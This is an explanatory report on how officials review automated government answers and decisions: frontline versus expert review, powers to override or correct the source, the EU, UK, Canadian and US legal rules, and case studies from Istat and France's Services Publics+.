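# Human review of automated government answers and decisions: frontline checks, expert monitoring and the power to change an output

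## What first- and second-level review of automated answers means

Government bodies use software to answer questions from the public and to make or prepare decisions on benefits, permits, taxes and fines. Human review means that officials check what the software produces. In many agencies, frontline staff do the first level of review by checking individual outputs while they deal with a person or a case, and a smaller group of experts does the second by monitoring the system as a whole. Arrangements differ greatly in how much either group can do about a wrong output.

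A woman on a means-tested benefit (one that shrinks as other income rises) receives 400 euros from her aunt to replace a broken washing machine. She asks the benefits agency's online assistant whether the money will affect her benefit. The assistant wrongly replies that a cash gift counts as income and will reduce her next payment. The agency's rules exempt one-off gifts of this size. A few days later she phones about a change of address, and the service agent who takes the call can see the exchange. Six weeks after that, an expert who monitors the assistant samples two hundred answers, including the one she received.

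Two qualified people have now looked at the answer. Whether that did the woman any good depends on which of four powers they had:

- to see the output, with enough of the question and the facts to judge it;
- to hold it back until someone has cleared it;
- to change it for this claimant;
- to change the system behind it, so that the next person with a gift gets a different answer.

The agent could not hold the answer back because the woman had already read it by the time the agent saw it. If the agent may tell her that the answer was wrong and may correct the note in her file, the agent has the power of override, which means replacing, reversing or disregarding an automated output in a particular case. If the agent can only use a "report a problem" button, and the agency forbids its staff to contradict the assistant, this is flag-only review, in which a person can report a wrong output but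 cannot change it or hold it back.

The expert has different powers. If the sample carries no names, the expert cannot contact the woman, but may well be able to rewrite the paragraph on gifts in the assistant's reference text. A change to the rules, data, model or text behind the outputs is a source correction. An expert who can make one may still be unable to correct any individual case. An agent can correct the answer for each person who calls, but the same wrong answer keeps going out to everyone who doesn't. An agency that promises "a human reviews the answers" has promised only that somebody sees them, not that the reviewer can correct a case or the source.

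### Answers, recommendations and decisions

The gift message is an automated output. The term covers any answer, score, recommendation or decision that software produces, whether the software uses fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model. An answer gives someone information. A recommendation goes to an official, who still has to decide. A decision has a legal effect on a person, such as granting or cutting a benefit, refusing a permit or imposing a fine. If the software had proposed to a caseworker that the agency deduct 400 euros, that would have been a recommendation, whereas making the deduction itself would have been a decision.

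Recommendations can turn into decisions while the paperwork stays the same. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers changed the Dutch student-grant office from the mid-1960s on. By the early 1980s its officers were still formally responsible for assessing each application. In practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. (Legal duties can turn on whether such an official really decides anything.)

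An automated answer can cause harm even though, unlike a decision, it has no legal effect. The woman may send the money back to her aunt. Someone who had not yet applied for the benefit might conclude that there was no point in applying, and would then never receive an official refusal or a letter explaining the right to object.

An American claimant lost money in this way, though the wrong answer came from a human official rather than software. The facts are in the Supreme Court's opinion in Schweiker v. Hansen, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 81-29c* (1981). On 12 June 1974 she spent about fifteen minutes with an agency field representative and asked whether she could get mother's insurance benefits. He told her, wrongly, that she could not. Under the agency's internal manual, staff were to recommend a written application to anyone unsure of their eligibility, but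 he did not, and she left without filing one. In May 1975 she learned that she was eligible. She applied and received the benefit with twelve months of arrears, the most that the statute allowed. She also asked for the twelve months before the 1974 interview, which an application on that day could have brought her.

The Court ruled against the claimant, who lost a year of benefits because of a conversation in which no one made a decision. The law required a written application for the benefit, the manual had no legal force, and the official's errors fell "far short" of conduct that might bind the government. The outcome was not obvious, since two justices dissented and a court of appeals had earlier sided with her.

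Congress softened the rule in 1989, and the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Application Date Based on Misinformation* (1994) put the change into regulations. The agency can now treat a person as having applied earlier. Its staff manual page *GN 00204.008 Misinformation* (2023) requires the claimant to show that wrong information from an employee deterred her from filing in time and that she lost monthly benefits as a result. An agency that moves such enquiries from a desk to a chatbot would do well to check whether a remedy for employees' mistakes also covers the chatbot's.

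In *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found that almost a dozen federal agencies had introduced or piloted automated guidance tools. These include the tax service's "Interactive Tax Assistant" and the immigration service's chatbot, "Emma". ACUS warned that users may rely too much on answers that seem personal.

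A wrong answer can harm someone other than the person who receives it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites New York City's MyCity chatbot, which falsely told business owners that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. An employer who acts on that answer has no reason to complain, and the workers never see the exchange.

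### Before release, during use and after release

The timing of a review determines which powers the reviewer can have. A reviewer can hold back an output only before release, when nobody outside the agency has seen it. During use, the output has reached the person who will rely on it, but that person has not yet acted. The phone call in the gift case falls in this period if the woman still has the 400 euros. After release, the exchange is over and people may have acted on what they read. A reviewer can then repair the individual case, if anyone can still trace it, and correct the source for later cases.

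Offices that worked on paper often checked decisions both before and after they went out. Bovens and Zouridis describe how municipal social services in the Netherlands used to have a staff lawyer review a welfare worker's decision before it was sent. The citizen could then lodge an objection, which Dutch law obliges the agency to hear. The two automated systems that Bovens and Zouridis studied, for student grants and traffic fines, no longer had a routine human check before release. An official looked at a case only if the citizen objected or appealed.

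That relies on the person who knows least about the rules to notice errors. It also works badly for answers, because the woman with the washing machine has no reason to doubt what she read and has received no decision to object to.

Volume explains much of the change. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014, in a scheme with just under two million claimants, and that they settle about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns people submit each year. No agency will have officials read ten million assessments before release, so some selection is unavoidable. In the tax system, fraud-risk rules in the software pick out the returns that an official will handle. A wrong assessment that looks ordinary is released without an official checking it. Correcting it later can be difficult because other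 agencies may already have used the result in their own decisions.

### Two meanings of "first level" and "second level"

People who run help desks and call centres use "first level" and "second level" for the staff who resolve enquiries. The first level takes every call and passes whatever it cannot answer to specialists at the second. People who monitor automated systems use the same terms for those who check an output.

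Second-level support and second-level review are easy to confuse. A benefit law specialist who takes over a difficult question about gifts is providing second-level support, but has reviewed nothing if no software answered the question first. An analyst who reads two hundred sampled answers a week is doing second-level review, even without speaking to claimants or resolving enquiries. A manager who hears that "the second level deals with it" could easily believe that someone is monitoring the assistant when the agency only has specialists handling difficult questions.

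In the rest of this report, first-level review means a check of an individual output by the frontline staff member who deals with the person or the case. Second-level review means a check by monitoring experts, either of cases that colleagues pass up to them or of samples and patterns across many outputs. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority. It connects the two levels only if the recipient can do something that the sender could not.

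Reviewers at both levels can trust automated outputs too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output, or to miss its errors, because a machine produced it. The service agent shows this bias if she half remembers the exemption for gifts but tells the woman that the system must be right. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language models may make this worse, since they can produce persuasive explanations that do not reflect the real basis of an output. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring automated outputs that are correct. An agent who has seen the assistant get gifts wrong three times may start telling callers that a regular monthly allowance from a parent does not count either, even though the assistant was right that it does. A reviewer with more power to override can correct more of the machine's errors, but can also replace more of its correct answers with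 wrong ones.

### From caseworkers to system designers

The argument over how much discretion officials should have is older than the software. Discretion is an official's lawful room to choose between outcomes in a particular case. In the classic account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) called public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion "street-level bureaucrats". His standard examples are teachers, police officers and social workers. He granted that legislators and senior administrators set benefit levels and categories of eligibility. But rules leave gaps, caseloads are too large for individual attention, and workers develop routines for getting through the day. He argued that, for the citizen, those routines and individual choices together are the policy. In his view, society was not prepared to hand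 such choices to "machines and programmed formats".

Large parts of government did so anyway. Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three forms of organisation, and the student-grant office passed through all of them.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
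| Discretion of the officials who carry out the law | Ample | Little | None |

At street level, grant officers knew many of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also gave women less money than men, reasoning that a woman could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused a grant after he saw the applicant arrive by car. In the screen-level office, staff could not make such judgements, good or bad. Under an Act of 1986, they typed in the forms and the computer decided. Ten years later, the office had begun another reorganisation in which students entered the data themselves, and most of the remaining work was building and linking systems.

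Bovens and Zouridis limit the claim to agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under detailed legal rules, and the change comes most easily where the law has an if/then form. Within those limits they see gains, citing Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems, programs that apply coded rules to a case, supported the whole decision. Most of the errors arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level office may be the worst of the three forms, which would be a problem for anyone whose safeguard consists of an official in front of a screen.

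System designers now exercise discretion that caseworkers once had. In the gift case, a street-level caseworker would have read the rule on income, heard about the washing machine and decided. In a system-level agency, a project team would have decided long before what counts as income for every claimant. Designers regularly make such choices when they turn vague legal terms into definitions and decision trees, and Bovens and Zouridis regard these designers as the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. The team behind the student-finance system, for instance, built one reading of the travel-expense rules into the algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

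If Lipsky is right that the outputs add up to the policy, anyone who can change an output has a share in making policy, and anyone who can change the source has a much larger share. A frontline official who can override an output can do justice to circumstances the designers did not foresee, but can also be influenced by what they happen to see, such as a car outside the window. If frontline officials lack that power, the designers' interpretation governs every case until the designers or a court change it. Dutch drivers faced this problem after 1990. A public prosecutor had previously been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, neither the law nor the organisation allowed this under the automated scheme.

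They proposed hardship clauses that would let citizens present facts the algorithm has no field for. They also proposed that parliament examine the coded version of its laws much as it examines other rules.

Later research suggests that frontline staff have not lost all choice. Zouridis and colleagues report a study by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who found that staff in system-level agencies kept some hidden freedom of interpretation. Some officials also influence the result through the data they enter. For example, an agent who is not allowed to override the gift answer could record the 400 euros as a loan. This has the effect of an override but is not recorded as one, so the agency's monitoring experts will see a system that seems to work.

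Ministers and senior managers still have formal authority over software engineers and must approve each new application, as Zouridis and colleagues point out. Yet in the child-benefit and tax systems, even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process, so it is hard to see how a minister could have checked those rules.

Rystrøm and colleagues note that outside companies usually train language models, so a public body that deploys one can neither fully inspect nor fully control it. An expert who finds the wrong answer about gifts can rewrite the agency's own reference text, but if the fault lies in the model, the expert may have to ask a supplier to fix it.

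## What the law asks of a human reviewer

Some laws restrict decisions made without any human involvement, while others list certain systems as risky and require human oversight of them. Few require a person to review every automated output. A designer has to find out which systems each rule covers and how much power a reviewer needs for the review to count. Under most of these rules, a reviewer who can only flag an output does not have enough power.

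### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

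A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the person never complains. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, the judgment ended a dispute among lawyers on that point. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and a national or EU law that authorises the decision and sets suitable safeguards. Public agencies will nearly always need a law of this kind. Dutch law, for instance, permits automated decisions that don't involve profiling where a legal duty or public task makes them necessary, so a benefits office can settle routine claims by computer.

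Human involvement matters both before and after a decision. If a person is genuinely involved beforehand, the decision is not based solely on automation and the prohibition in Article 22 does not apply. If the agency relies on an exception instead, the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention afterwards, give her side and contest the result. This is of no value to her if the official who hears her objection cannot change the decision. Article 22 lists these minimum rights only for decisions based on consent or a contract, but the CJEU has held that national laws authorising automated decisions must provide them too.

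Data protection authorities in the EU read "solely" strictly, so that agencies cannot escape the article by adding a token official. On their reading, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the computer's result without any influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer who can only flag errors therefore does not meet the standard, however expert she is. For example, if the benefits agency's software deducts 400 euros for the washing-machine gift and the service agent can only report the mistake, the deduction still counts in law as solely automated.

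It is less clear whether the online assistant's wrong answer about the gift counts as a "decision". The CJEU interpreted the term broadly to include acts that have no legal effect but significantly affect the person. An answer that leads someone not to claim a benefit might qualify. But the Court was considering a score calculated about one person, and a general statement of the rules seems much less like a decision than such a score.

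### When a score is already the decision

The judgment is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved in the case. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the lending decisions.

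Any supplier of a recommendation tool could make the same argument. The CJEU rejected it because the German court had found that, in almost all cases, banks refused consumers whose scores were insufficient. Where a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is a decision under Article 22. The Court also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the score's logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have been the decision-maker, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally doesn't have that information.

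If a fraud score almost always leads to a stopped payment, a public agency should assume that a court could treat the score as the decision, even if a caseworker signs off afterwards.

How far the ruling applies within a single agency is less certain. The Court's concern about a gap depended on one organisation producing the score and another making the decision. The Court also did not need to examine how a bank employee reviews a score, so it set no minimum for human involvement. An acceptance rate alone can't show whether a review was adequate. A caseworker who agrees with 98 recommendations out of 100 may be properly checking a good system's output or accepting a bad system's output without proper checks. To tell which, a court would need to know what else she looked at and whether she could have decided differently.

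The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, applied Article 22 to government soon afterwards. In April 2024 the government asked it about software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for closer inspection, and it replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). In a later letter, it restated its conditions for using such risk selection without a specific statute. An agency using it must investigate and counter the risk of discrimination and check periodically whether discrimination still occurs. The selection must not lead directly to significant consequences for the person.

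Austria's public employment service (AMS) built a system that estimated job seekers' chances on the labour market. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the system took no account of motivation, addiction, debts or housing. Advisers were supposed to consider the person's situation as well, and to record any disagreement the job seeker had with their assessment. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, objecting, among other things, that the advisers' power to override it rested on non-binding internal guidelines.

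The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. The higher court overturned its ruling in 2023 and sent the case back. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that on 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. The court found that the system did not make prohibited automated decisions, because advisers had full authority to decide and could use additional information to override it. However, VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had already had to delete the data and that the project is over.

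Designers still have good reason to take the authority's objection about guidelines seriously, because a manager can quickly withdraw an internal instruction and a claimant may never learn that it existed. An agency that relies on its staff's power to override should put that power in a binding rule and record its use.

### What regulators mean by meaningful

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation text for organisations that design such reviews (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The authority writes that the reviewer, whom it calls an "assessor", must be allowed to overrule the outcome and must do so when necessary. In one of its examples, a manager receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the software has linked it to the wrong person. He has the formal authority to overrule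 the alert but cannot use it, because nobody has ever told him how to change anything in the system.

The authority also wants reviewers to be able to consider facts that the software lacks. An address field may be empty because the person has a protected address, or an amount may look fraudulent because someone misplaced a comma. If the reviewer cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. Reviewers need more than the right to reject an output, because a reviewer who sees only the data the software used and cannot ask for more can do little beyond repeating the software's assessment.

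The authority considers human involvement less meaningful when the reviewer only checks a finished result, especially if nobody can see how the software reached it. It sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it regards daily quotas as a warning sign. It also accepts that one person may not understand both the subject and the algorithm. In that case, caseworkers can work with colleagues who know the software, which the authority calls a "team-in-the-loop". First- and second-level reviewers could therefore meet the standard together, provided that between them they can change the particular decision before it takes effect.

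None of this is binding law, and a court could take a different view of any part of it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents to the consultation asked the authority to clarify the status of its guidance. The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

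The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch #2/2025* in September 2025. It defines human oversight as active involvement by at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Someone who can only report errors doesn't meet the last of these conditions. The EDPS considers oversight most consequential while the system is running, because a person can then still stop an output before it takes effect.

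One of its examples is the British exam grades of 2020. Exams were cancelled, so the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so its expertise did not help those students.

The EDPS also recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated autonomously and arrange oversight accordingly. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so an agency cannot cite it as a statement of what Article 22 requires. The recommendation is a cautious working rule and fits SCHUFA well.

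The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 from a right into a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EU data protection regulators want to keep the prohibition. Benefits agencies can seldom rely on the contract exception, but a weaker general rule could still affect how courts read the rest of the article.

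### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 classifies systems by their intended use, and having a human sign each decision does not remove a system from the Act's scope. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Other entries cover asylum and visa applications, access to education and certain police work. Annex III has no separate entry for ordinary permits or traffic fines.

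A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an official's assessment. It cannot make this argument for a system that profiles people. The AI Act does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, so many programs fall outside it. The Dutch student-grant computer, which applied coded rules, would probably be one of them, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to it.

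A chatbot that only explains the rules is not high-risk merely because a government runs it. The Act requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, but it does not require an official to review the answers. If the agency connects the assistant to claimants' files and has it work out whether 400 euros alters this woman's entitlement, however, the assistant starts to look like a tool that evaluates eligibility. An agency that adds functions one at a time could move its chatbot into the high-risk category without any single project prompting a legal check.

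For high-risk systems, Article 14 sets requirements for the design. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
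- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, which is the agency that uses the system. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor how the system works, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An agency that develops its own system is both provider and deployer.

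One article can be met while the other is not. A supplier may build a working override function that the agency forbids its staff to use. Or the agency's manual may authorise overrides when the screen offers only "confirm" and "report".

The Act does not require every official who sees an output to hold all these powers. On a fair reading, an agency could limit frontline staff to flagging errors and let a second-level team override outputs, as long as that team receives the case in time and can act on it. An expert who only samples anonymous outputs afterwards may help with monitoring under Article 26, but someone else has to meet the override requirement in Article 14.

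Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Two levels of review satisfy this rule only if both people check the same match before anyone acts, so sampling matches later is not enough. EU or national law can waive the double check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate.

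These duties were originally due in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, including benefit systems, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout, so an agency whose reviewers cannot change a decision today cannot rely on the postponement.

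### The United Kingdom, Canada and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

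Failing that test has milder consequences than in the EU. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as the health information that disability benefit decisions almost always require. A reviewer who can only flag an output cannot provide meaningful involvement before the decision is made. That alone does not necessarily make the decision unlawful, but the agency then needs someone else who can change it when the claimant objects.

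Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019 and last revised it in June 2025. It binds most federal departments and covers systems that make administrative decisions or related assessments about clients, including tools that only support an official. The department first rates the system's impact from I to IV, according to how serious and how reversible the effects are. Software can decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

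An official who can only report a faulty output does not make a final decision in any ordinary sense, so this kind of review does not meet the Directive's requirement at the two upper levels. At the lower levels, the department does not need a person to review outputs before release, but it must still tell clients what recourse they have. A general enquiry service would normally fall outside the Directive because it makes no administrative decision.

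Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, governs how American federal agencies use AI. It defines an AI use as "high-impact" if the output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes decisions about access to critical government services. A use remains high-impact even when a caseworker signs the decision, if the AI output was still a principal basis for it.

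Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to introduce minimum practices for these uses. The practices include testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring, training for operators, and human oversight and intervention suited to the use. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop the use, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

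The memorandum is less specific than the AI Act about what a reviewer must be able to do, and it contains no list that mentions overriding or reversing an output. An agency could perhaps defend letting frontline reviewers only flag outputs if supervisors intervened quickly, but a human appeal that could not change the outcome would not be a real appeal. The memorandum is also easier to replace than a statute because it is an instruction from the executive to its own agencies.

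### Officials must keep an open mind

A related and much older common-law rule forbids officials to "fetter" a discretion that a statute gives them, which means binding themselves in advance to a policy that allows no exceptions. The rule applies equally to paper policies and software, and it does not depend on whether personal data is involved or how AI is defined.

The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, decided by the House of Lords in 1970. The ministry could give businesses grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost just under £20 each, and the ministry refused it a grant. Lord Reid reasoned that a large authority could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided that it would always listen to anyone with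 something new to say. The ministry had listened to British Oxygen, so the House of Lords upheld the refusal.

An automated output can serve the same role as the £25 policy. An agency may let software produce the usual result, but someone must be able to hear why a particular case differs and act on that. If staff must follow the output and nobody above them can depart from it, the agency has probably fettered its discretion. Flag-only review at the first level can meet this test if the service agent escalates the claimant's circumstances to someone with the power to decide otherwise.

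The rule helps only where the law leaves a choice. In the gift case, the regulations exempt the 400 euros and leave the official no discretion, so counting the money as income is a plain legal error. Had the law instead allowed officials to disregard gifts "in exceptional cases", a program that counted every gift would have removed a choice that parliament had given them. German law addresses this in advance by allowing an authority to issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

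Legislators can authorise computers to make decisions. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make many benefit decisions for the minister, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. Without such a law, it may be unclear whether a decision was made at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to release him from further interest on his debt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The tax office could still pursue the interest, so the taxpayer, like the American claimant who lost a year of benefits, bore the cost of trusting the message he was sent.

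| Jurisdiction and rule | Trigger | Power required of the reviewer | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Authority and competence to change the decision, on the regulators' reading | May 2018 |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI, including systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
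| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Change the result when the person contests it | February 2026 |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal administrative decision or related assessment | Make the final decision at impact levels III and IV | April 2019; latest revision June 2025 |
| US: memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Intervention suited to the use; human review on appeal, where appropriate | April 2025; minimum practices due April 2026 |
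| Common-law countries: fettering rule | Statute gives an official discretion | Consider the individual case and depart from the usual result | Long-standing case law |

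## Dividing the work between frontline staff and monitoring experts

Whether a doubtful answer reaches someone who can change it in time depends on fairly mundane choices: which answers the software releases automatically, what makes it hand a case to a person, what that person sees on screen, and who may edit the text that the next answer will come from. Istat, Italy's national statistical office, has described its choices in some detail, so its service is a good example for following an enquiry from start to finish.

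### An enquiry at Istat

Istat runs an enquiry service for the households and businesses that have to fill in its surveys. Bosso, Fazzi and Francescangeli, in *Artificial intelligence as a support for survey respondents*, report that the service handled 269,359 requests in 2023, about 77 per cent by phone and the rest by email. Operators employed by an outside contractor settled 91.2 per cent of them with standard answers and passed the other 8.8 per cent, nearly 24,000 requests, to Istat's own experts.

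Six in ten requests were about access problems such as lost passwords, and another quarter were for general information. The requests that experts handled tended to involve matters that no script covers well, such as what a question means for a particular firm or what to do about someone who refuses to take part.

In 2024 Istat planned to place software ahead of both frontline staff and monitoring experts. For example, a baker who closed her shop in March might receive a letter in October telling her to complete a business survey. If she used the web chat to ask whether she still had to, her question could go through seven steps under the plan.

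| Step | Who acts | What they see | What they can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The baker and the chatbot | Her question, her identity and the survey, partly taken from her login | She can rephrase the question or add facts |
| Classification | The software | The text of the request | Which of 54 categories the request falls into |
| Answer | The software | The category and the reference articles that belong to it | The wording of the answer, which goes straight to her |
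| Frontline handling | A contractor's operator | The request and her earlier contacts with Istat | The category, and the answer she receives |
| Escalation | The same operator | A problem that the articles do not solve | Who deals with it |
| Expert correction | An Istat expert on the survey | The case and the gap in the articles | The answer she receives, and the draft of a new article |
| Return to the system | A supervisor | The draft article | Whether it joins the reference texts that later refine the model |

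A person becomes involved only if the software cannot classify the request or the baker is dissatisfied with the answer. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that a closed business can ignore the letter, she will probably be satisfied. The system can then close her request as resolved without an operator or expert reading the exchange. Istat can fine people who ignore a compulsory survey, so she may discover the mistake when she receives a penalty notice.

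The operators and experts therefore handle the work that the software could not finish, which is mostly second-level support. The plan includes no second-level review of answers that people accepted. An operator carries out first-level review when a dissatisfied user arrives and the chatbot's answer is still in the record.

Under the old scheme, operators chose from 24 overlapping categories, so two operators, or the same operator on different days, could file identical requests differently. An expert who counts problems under "obligation to answer" will then miss those filed under "general information". Inconsistent labels also affect the software, because a classifier learns from past requests that people have labelled, and the inconsistencies make its classifications inconsistent too. Istat drew up the 54 categories to remove the overlaps, and kept a much shorter list for the phone menu.

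### Projected savings and what followed

Istat expected the new service to cut staff time by about half. Its staff and contractors had spent 1,435,048 minutes on requests in 2023. Bosso and colleagues subtracted 40 per cent for "case deflection", meaning requests that the software settles without an operator, and then 21 per cent of the remainder for faster handling. That left 680,213 minutes, a cut of 52.6 per cent, although the paper gives 51.6.

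Both rates are assumptions. The 40 per cent comes from the research firm Forrester and the 21 per cent from other studies, and Istat expected to reach them only gradually. The saving may be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the requests handled by software would have taken operators the average time, a little over five minutes, when software is more likely to take over the short ones. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to check the software's answers. It would even count the wrong answer the baker received as a saving, since that conversation ended without an operator.

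Slides by Bosso and colleagues gave July 2024 as the launch date. *Percorsi e applicazioni dell'intelligenza artificiale in Istat* (Letardi and Pace, 2026) described the contact centre as including a virtual assistant built on language models, which serves both people who want data and people who have to answer surveys. It is unclear whether the assistant keeps close to 40 per cent of respondents' requests from reaching staff, or how often it is right.

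Istat's other publications do little to settle this. *Risultati della rilevazione sulla soddisfazione degli utenti* (2026) covers only people who contacted the office in 2025 for data, certificates and similar services and chose to fill in a questionnaire. It does not cover survey respondents like the baker. *Costi contabilizzati per servizi a utenti e rispondenti Anno 2025* (2026) does cover help for respondents, but it reports costs and staffing, not the quality of the answers.

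### Drafts that an official has to send

On the website of the French government's Services Publics+ programme, people describe their dealings with public services, and officials from the service concerned reply. Since late 2023, a language model has suggested wording for those replies. According to DITP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service des usagers et des agents* (2025), a press release from the directorate that runs the programme, officials may edit, complete or delete the draft before they approve it and send it themselves. The reply carries a notice that AI helped to write it.

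An agent in this position can correct a reply before anyone relies on it, but apparently cannot change the system, since the press release mentions no way for edits to reach the people who maintain the tool. The same wrong sentence could therefore keep appearing in new drafts, even after several agents have deleted it. The agency could fix this fairly easily by keeping each draft alongside the reply that was sent. The differences between them would give monitoring experts a list of likely errors.

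DITP reports that the average response time fell from 19 days to 3. It also reports that 68 per cent of users found AI-assisted replies useful, compared with 57 per cent for replies without AI, and that 75 per cent of agents consider the tool helpful.

These figures are encouraging but weak evidence, because the press release gives no method, sample sizes or dates. Response times may have fallen partly because managers pressed for speed or assigned more staff. If agents used the drafts mainly for easy comments, those replies would have scored better anyway. Users can also find a reply useful when it is wrong. DITP does not report the share of drafts that agents changed, which would be the most informative number for judging the review.

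In the summary of their report, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, French government inspectors Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026) also cite the fall from 19 days to 3, but they attribute it to a document-search tool rather than to drafting. This looks like the same figure, not a second measurement.

The arrangement also suits the task. Between the site's opening and February 2025, people posted just over 95,000 comments about 40 services, far fewer than the requests Istat handled in a single year. Agents reply to accounts of good and bad experiences, and much of that work doesn't depend on an exact legal rule.

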